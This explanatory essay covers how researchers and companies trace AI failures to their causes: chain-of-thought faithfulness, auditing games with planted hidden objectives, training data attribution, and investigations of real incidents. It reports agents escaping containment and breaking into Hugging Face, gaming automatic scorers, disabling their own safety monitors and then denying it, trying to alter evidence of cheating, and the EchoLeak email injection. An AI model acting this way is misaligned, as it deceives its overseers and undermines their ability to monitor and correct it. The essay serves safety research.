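A citation in Audita is an agent's own account of why it acted, and the replay checks that account. A chain of thought is also the model's own account, but it usually goes unchecked. If an agent writes that it deleted a file because the file was a duplicate, an overseer may conclude that the agent is bad at recognising duplicates and try to fix that. This would be the wrong repair if something else led to the deletion.

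A model's written reasoning may mislead by leaving out a reason that mattered or including one that didn't. Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time, so an overseer reading only the reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

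Testing for the second means changing a step of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a formula for this. If q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the original steps and s′ₖ is a replacement that contradicts step k, the new answer is

a\* = f(q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, s′ₖ, s\*ₖ₊₁, …, s\*ₙ)

where the starred steps are ones that the model writes afresh after the change. This is close to the test for a decisive error, except that it makes a step wrong instead of putting it right.

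A changed answer isn't always good evidence that the step mattered, because a strange sentence might confuse the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore uses edits that should lead to a particular new answer. Suppose a model writes that a shop sold 12 apples in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, and answers 17. If an edit changes the 12 to 14 and the model answers 19, it used the number. If it answers 3, the edit may only have confused it. If it still answers 17, it probably got the number from somewhere else.

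An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may never have used the step, or may have noticed the error and corrected it. The step could also have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient, like the oven temperature and the wrong mixture, either of which would have ruined the batch. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that models sometimes bypass an inserted error, and concludes that task difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters. That makes sense, since a model can often solve an easy problem without writing out its reasoning. If so, written reasoning is likely to be better causal evidence for long, difficult work than for routine actions.

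*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes switching off groups of features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations. Features active both in direct answers and in written reasoning accounted for essentially all of the effect on the model's reasoning, and those active only during written reasoning added nothing further. In that experiment, at least, writing out the reasoning seems to have relied on the same internal causes as answering directly.

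A chain of thought is still a good source of hypotheses about what caused an error. An overseer can test them by editing the suspect step and re-running the agent several times. But this test works only for causes that appear in the text, and the hint experiments show that some important causes don't.

### When every agent does its own job

Some failures are caused by something that no agent did. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all used the same Claude model. In the main test, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each team had a manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers, who each wrote one part.

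The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Both goals couldn't be met. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models.

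Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. They had a model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Agents that saw a problem outside their own part of the program sometimes ignored it, explained it away or passed it on.

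The researchers then tried several changes to the team. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, worked much better. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements worked best of all. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, and how much of the improvement remained after adjusting for whether anyone tested, noticed and fixed the problem:

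| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Remaining after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams, and 76 percent of the safety lead's effect. They account for almost none of the document's effect, which probably came from making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. These figures come from a statistical analysis of observed behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that controlled each behaviour directly. The model that labelled the logs also had access to each program's performance, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to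 support each one with a quotation.

The explanation worked less well on a second task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams were again less safe, though Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The lead and document together remained the most reliable remedy. In a third test, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

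Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test whether a safety lead makes failures easier to attribute, but I think it probably does. In the ordinary team, an investigator might find that all eight programmers followed their instructions and that nobody had a duty to test the result. With a safety lead, the investigator can check whether the lead ran the complete program, what it saw and what it did next. If the lead missed a problem it should have caught, it is at fault under Chen and colleagues' definition. The programmer who introduced the problem may still need correcting, so the investigator would also have to look for the step where the problem began.

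## Audits of models with planted faults

Logs help when something went wrong in a particular run. A fault that training has left in the model itself can affect any run, and auditors looking for one usually can't tell what they have missed. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a fault of its choosing, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. Comparing their findings with the planted fault shows whether they missed it.

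Auditors can succeed to different degrees, by describing the bad behaviour, identifying the objective or rule behind it, or identifying the training data or reward that produced it. Most auditing games score only the behaviour or the objective, so their success rates are weaker evidence about attribution than they appear.

### A model trained to please its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes and asking for tips. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the researchers planted the fault:

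1. They added documents about an invented University of Oxford study to the model's pretraining text. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for chocolate in recipes.
2. They used further training, including reinforcement learning, to teach the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

An auditor who notices that the model adds chocolate to recipes has described one behaviour. The model's objective is to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, which comes from the invented study and the training that rewarded acting on it. The difference matters for repair because retraining the model on ordinary recipes would leave its other behaviours unchanged. An auditor who knew the objective could predict many of them.

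The untrained biases help show that the model had learned more than a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025) planted the same fault in a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training it to act on most of the biases also made it act more often on five that this training had left out.

The original game scored teams on whether they found the model's planted objective, and three of the four human teams did. Training data seems to have been the most important evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this model relied crucially on access to that data. Even the tools for examining activations may have worked partly by helping auditors search the data. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into recurring features. AI auditors could win with an autoencoder trained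 on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained without the invented study.

Researchers also found clues in the model's behaviour. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about reward-model biases, compared with 11.4 percent when it continued a third-person description of an assistant. At the higher rate, 20 samples have a 91 percent chance of including at least one clue. But neither technique worked on the replicated model after extra training against confessing, so this kind of evidence depends heavily on how well the people who planted the fault hid it.

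The replication also found a feature that could connect the behaviour to its source. It was active when the model acted on its biases, such as recommending films or using needless decimal places, and when it read about the invented study. However, it also responded to chemistry and technology, and nobody ran a game to test whether auditors would have made the connection.

### Auditors that can play more than once

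Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that can start afresh each time. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its activations found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

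If attempts were independent, at least one in five would succeed half of the time (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). The pooled result is lower, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling often failed to pick out the right answer. Success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model, since the researchers developed the agent on the same game.

Two other agents examined only models' behaviour. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and 88 percent of its runs produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the conversations it flagged.

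Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested whether an agent could find the objective without the training data. They trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Rewarding better reconstructions encouraged informative descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents found the objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with these descriptions and in less than 3 percent without them, even when they had other tools for examining activations. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

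The descriptions mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to the objective behind it, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. This is good evidence that describing a behaviour and explaining it are separate tasks.

However, the scoring didn't distinguish finding the objective from finding its source. An agent won if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models. The agent could use either activations or the invented study as evidence, so it could win without finding any of the data responsible for the objective.

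Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later training data, apparently because they assumed that misalignment starts late in training. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

### AuditBench

Auditing one model with one fault can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Across these models they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing.

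Their investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Vague answers don't count. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses the same scoring, gives "the model seems biased" as an example of a failure. The benchmark scores the behaviour, including any condition that triggers it, but not the training data that produced it.

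| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Behaviour named |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Activations adjusted to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of another agent's test conversations | 30.9% |
| A helper that wrote the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that had the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that had the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

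The last three tools use an auxiliary model to generate many varied prompts. Without this help, the investigator did no better with the same techniques than with chat alone. Tools for examining activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across the tools, the investigator named 51.3 percent of the behaviours planted with documents and protected by the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2 percent of those planted with conversations and protected by the stronger training. Having the model continue plain text worked especially well on models trained on documents, probably because it prompted them to produce text like those documents.

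One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it wrote users' messages, the users it made up claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue about the training data led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the investigator named the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The investigator rarely named it when limited to chatting with the model.

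Good evidence didn't always lead to the right diagnosis. One model's planted fault was that it became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. An overseer who made the same mistake might try to stop the model agreeing with users instead of correcting its growing enthusiasm.

### Tracing a behaviour to training data

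Training data attribution tries to find the examples that taught a model something. The direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes, but checking every example this way would take a separate training run for each. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

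influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. H, the Hessian, measures how the training loss curves, and so how far the parameters would move if the example had less weight. A high score means that learning from z probably also made z′ more likely.

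Suppose a model has one parameter, an estimate of delivery time, and is trained on three deliveries that took 1, 2 and 9 days. Training sets the estimate to their average, 4 days. Without the 9-day delivery, it would be 1.5 days, a fall of 2.5 days. The influence estimate of that fall is (9 − 4)/3, or about 1.67 days. It is too low because it treats removing a third of the data as a tiny change. With thousands of examples, the error would almost disappear.

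The method has more serious problems with language models. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. The effect of removing one example also varies randomly between training runs. If a thousand documents teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the method can miss their combined effect. The simple counterfactual test fails in the same way when either of two errors alone would have ruined a batch.

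Nobody can compute H exactly for a large language model, so researchers approximate it, usually with an extra pass over the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including failed runs, on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. Even at that size, they scored only a sample of about five million sentences for each question.

To test the method, they removed every sentence with a particular property from the training data, trained a second model on the rest, and checked what it failed to learn. They then checked how many of the ten sentences the method scored highest had the property. Up to 86 percent did for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30 percent did for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent.

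These scores understate the method somewhat, because a sentence without the property can still help teach it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". This indirect learning also makes it harder to tell which data a piece of knowledge came from. One of the full models knew about 113 of the facts that its training text supported, and removing the supporting sentences caused it to lose only 52.

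Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model generates its own training examples. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small model to answer one nonsense word with another by giving extra reward to some of its early attempts. These attempts were known to cause the behaviour because, in a closely matched setup, removing them and retraining reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random attempts had no effect.

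About 40 percent of the attempts that the attribution methods picked were the right ones, compared with 9 percent by chance. But ranking attempts by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had mostly found the period when training changed the model, and within that period they did no better than chance. This was partly because every attempt in a training step shared one score. Scoring attempts separately gave results that changed from run to run. This is a single experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but other studies should also use ranking by gradient size as a control.

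Some newer methods look for training data related to a general concept instead of a single output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) uses directions in a model's activations that correspond to a behaviour. Simple approximations of this method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions on models with planted misalignment, and needed much less computation. An overseer may also be able to trace a fault to one stage of training by comparing the model before and after that stage, a technique called model diffing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it can be hard to show that the training caused a feature found in the later model.

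### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Auditors in most games know that the model probably has a fault. Two games also included harmless models, and scored only whether auditors could tell which models were faulty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors couldn't reliably distinguish models that hid their abilities from models that didn't, and they suspected harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result with models that sabotaged work but hadn't been trained to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified them, but the agent's own summary missed some because clear evidence from individual conversations was hard to find among thousands of others.

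A model may not reliably show the fault planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An auditor who fails on one of the other six may have had little to find.

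How easily auditors find a fault also depends on how readily the model's output describes it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in 163 models and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model's output described its bias and how often an auditor without access to the model's activations found it. An audit's success rate therefore depends on the models tested as well as the auditing method.

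Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while natural faults may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that direct training can make a fault harder to find, because the model never has to reason about it in writing.

Evidence from training data attribution suggests that natural faults are harder to trace than planted ones. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes tests of many attribution methods on OLMo, an open language model. The methods worked when the researchers had mixed harmful examples into harmless data. But for most of the behaviours that the model had learned from its ordinary training data, removing the examples the methods selected did no better than removing examples at random. For instance,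 removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2 percent of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

One exception is Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which describes a natural fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model had begun to comply with some harmful requests after a stage of training. Retraining it without the examples that the method flagged significantly reduced the problem. Company investigations have also sometimes traced other natural faults to particular data.

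The number of causes may explain much of the difference. Most auditing games have one planted objective or behaviour, and the game's makers know its source. The OLMo researchers found that training on only a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems, could reproduce most of the model's general habits as an assistant. If many parts of the data are each enough to produce a habit, an auditor could correctly name one of them, yet removing it would not change the habit.

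## Investigations of real failures at AI companies

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports the best-documented attempt by a company to trace a naturally occurring fault. It explains why the company's models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Unlike auditors of a model with a planted fault, investigators of a real failure have no known cause to check their diagnosis against. They can test it only by making comparisons and seeing whether the repair works. Investigations of more serious failures have mostly been less conclusive than OpenAI's.

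### A reward for goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the new model GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and OpenAI investigated the cause.

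One mention of a goblin does no harm, so no single response was a failure. The fault existed only in the total number of mentions across responses. OpenAI therefore had no decisive step to find and had to look for a faulty component.

The first clue came from comparing the personalities that ChatGPT's users could choose. One of these, Nerdy, was instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But Nerdy's instructions encouraged whimsical language, so this comparison couldn't show whether the training was also a cause.

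OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that certain tasks lead to both more creature words and higher scores.

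It doesn't separate the word from the style around it. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that playfulness. Researchers could check by replacing the word and scoring the response again. The result would affect how to fix the problem, because a reward for playfulness could teach the model some other tic. OpenAI did find other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

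A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. So the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It could also reinforce itself, because developers use some of a model's outputs as examples for further training. A search of the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

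In mid-March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. Although that model never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions. More than five months passed between the first count of goblins and the published explanation.

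The diagnosis is convincing because the findings fit together: the goblin habit was concentrated in one setting, the reward favored it, and it spread during training. The evidence still lacks a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the reward, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI also didn't estimate how much of the habit in GPT-5.5 came from the reward and how much from recycled outputs. Because it removed both, the habit's absence from a successor wouldn't show how much each contributed. The investigators could also find the fault by searching for a word, which most investigators won't be able to do.

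### When several changes interact

OpenAI had a harder attribution problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

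OpenAI therefore fixed the problem before explaining it. It first blamed too much focus on short-term user feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated diagnosis. The update had combined several changes, including to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared this second account to a good postmortem of a service outage. He had found the first "relatively thin".

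Testing one change at a time can miss an interaction of this kind. Suppose an update includes three changes that each add a little sycophancy, and users notice only when at least two are present. Adding any one of them to the old model looks safe, and removing any one from the new model doesn't fix the fault. Each change, like the oven temperature and the wrong mixture, has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's account. Testing every combination would take 2³ = 8 models for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

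OpenAI reported no experiment of this kind and called its diagnosis an "early assessment". It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI was much surer about what had gone wrong in its evaluation of the model. The model generally did well on automatic tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call". The evaluation error was easier to locate than the training fault because OpenAI knew what the tests, users and expert testers had each shown and why it had gone ahead.

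The fault lies in the decision to launch under Chen and colleagues' definition, but probably somewhere in the training under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Possibly no single change in the training meets the second definition.

### A known mistake with an uncertain effect

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a failure in which investigators knew the mistake and had to look for its effects. During some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, the automatic graders had access to the models' chains of thought. This is risky because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to omit incriminating thoughts, which would make its reasoning less useful to monitors. OpenAI found the mistake after building a system to detect such cases and running it on past training.

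It concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, saw an early draft and examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had two main arguments:

1. Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores.
2. A measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on this measure. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

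Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but not against a small but important one. Judging the first argument requires knowing how much graders disagree anyway. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and measured ordinary disagreement by varying the prompt slightly. If changing the prompt alone changes 3 percent of verdicts, the comparison could easily miss a 1 percent change caused by the reasoning.

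The second argument could miss a change in something the model rarely writes. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a desire for power in its reasoning, and the grader marks it down only then. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of that model's episodes, so this would happen in

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of them, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) If the training run involved ten trillion tokens, which is a guess in the review, those episodes would contain about 150 million tokens. That might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the desire without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the overall measure would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewers that they thought this scenario unlikely but couldn't share the reasons.

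OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded particular features of chains of thought. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the amount of training tested wasn't enough to change various features. The reviewers found this evidence compelling for the features tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but doubted that a rare admission would respond to training at the same rate.

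The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the mistake had raised about using the models, and estimated a chance of perhaps 3 percent that training suppressed signs of dangerous goals. These personal estimates depend on trusting OpenAI. A reader who suspected the company of selecting favourable evidence would need to know more, including how much reinforcement learning was used, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

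Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of its episodes, mostly near the end of training.

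Finding the larger error should have been easy. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. At a rate of 8 percent, the chance of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98 percent

At 0.01 percent, it is only about 1 percent. For rare errors, developers could change the chain of thought in many episodes, keep everything else the same and see whether the reward changes. This applies the counterfactual test to the judge, and developers can run it automatically before training begins. The test would locate the faulty grader but wouldn't reveal what earlier models had learned from that grader.

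### Tracing misconduct back to training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report that August, OpenAI looked for causes in both the test and the agents' training.

The test contained 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the discussions when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. OpenAI concluded that impossible tasks and the models' persistence had contributed to the misconduct.

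The comparison is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of their difficulty from the effect of the extra time agents probably spent on them. Researchers could separate the two by stopping agents after the same amount of work on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

A hard task also doesn't explain why the agents cheated instead of giving up. OpenAI searched models' written reasoning from past training and found episodes in which agents reached a result by unintended means and were rewarded. Such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. On this account, part of the fault lay in graders that couldn't tell cheating from honest work, so the root cause was a judge error that training repeated many times. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio offers a similar explanation in *OpenAI discloses four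 more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The same article describes a grader whose errors were easier to see. An agent had taken hospital data from a government website without permission, and the grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. Since the grader was scoring a research task, the fault may have been in its instructions more than in its judgement. If so, replacing the grader with a better model would achieve little.

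The rise in cheating during training doesn't prove that the rewarded episodes caused the later misconduct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more demanding kind of investigation proposed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Outside researchers would be able to run the models, interview staff, search the training data and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. They would also ask whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

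The outside investigation that did take place was much smaller. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw reasoning, but covered only events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier training.

The outside investigators still disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI described agents looking for the solutions to the test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as genuine. If so, removing the impossible tasks might not be enough, because an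 agent could have the same reason to deceive the scorer on a task it merely found difficult.

Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt the agents received. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences.

### Knowing the step but not the reason

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases where it could say when its agents had gone wrong but not why. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off alerts to the company's security team on 3 October, citing an earlier instruction not to send messages. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed a safety monitor while making one program match another, then told the user it hadn't.

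The records show how each agent came to its decision. In *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, Zorz (2026) writes that the first agent initially decided that the instruction didn't cover safety alerts but later reversed itself. The second had been told never to disable the monitor, but when it handed the work to another agent, it asked for monitoring only "as appropriate". Both agents then took the looser wording as permission. The handover is a good candidate for the decisive error, because the monitor would probably have stayed on if the second agent had passed on the original instruction.

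That doesn't explain why the agent loosened the instruction. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives the two explanations OpenAI was considering, overzealous instruction-following and a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if the agent was overzealous, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might still look for another way to avoid being watched.

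OpenAI plans three kinds of test. The first uses pairs of similar situations. For example, researchers could ask an agent to copy a program that lacks a safety monitor, and then one that lacks a spelling checker. An agent that removed both equally often would probably have no particular aversion to monitoring. The second test has agents continue many times from the same point, which would show how often they make the same choice. This wouldn't reveal the reason on its own, but researchers could change the instructions and see whether the choice changes. The third examines the models' activations.

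OpenAI has set the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. ABC News reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI could act before it understood the cause, but blocking one kind of action is a narrower repair than going back to a model without the fault.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators would need to choose between explanations like these. It divides causes into system factors, such as training data and rewards; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an instruction. One failure can involve all three, because a cognitive error usually has causes in the system or its context. The term "cognitive error" doesn't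 imply that an agent thinks like a person.

Different records help to test different causes:

| Record | Causes it helps to test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log of changes to each model version | system | which changes went into the GPT-4o update |
| User's prompt and outside information | contextual | whether the wording encouraged the agents in the Hugging Face case |
| Tool versions, states and errors | contextual | whether a customer-service agent gave generic advice because it couldn't look up an order |
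| Model's reasoning and actions | all three | when the October agents reinterpreted their instructions |
| Exact settings and access to the model | all three, by reconstruction | whether an agent makes the same choice again |

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to illustrate how missing records limit an investigation. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. Public information was enough for them to identify the email as a contextual factor and poor filtering as a system factor. It wasn't enough to tell whether Copilot had failed to detect that the hidden command was hostile, or had detected this and followed it anyway. Investigators would need the assistant's inputs, reasoning and outputs, as well as details of Microsoft's defences and the later fix.

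These records are sensitive and expensive to keep. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete activity logs for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation begins, and keep logs longer where failures are likely or could be severe. They cite Anthropic's 2025 default of 30 days, with up to two years for violations of its rules. Thirty days can be too short, since Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of three incidents from June 2026 only in August or September, when logs kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

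Investigators also need records they can trust. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to alter evidence of their own cheating, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had started to cover up misbehaviour.

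### Which cases become public

Companies decide which of these investigations outsiders can read. OpenAI created a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September 2026, after admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

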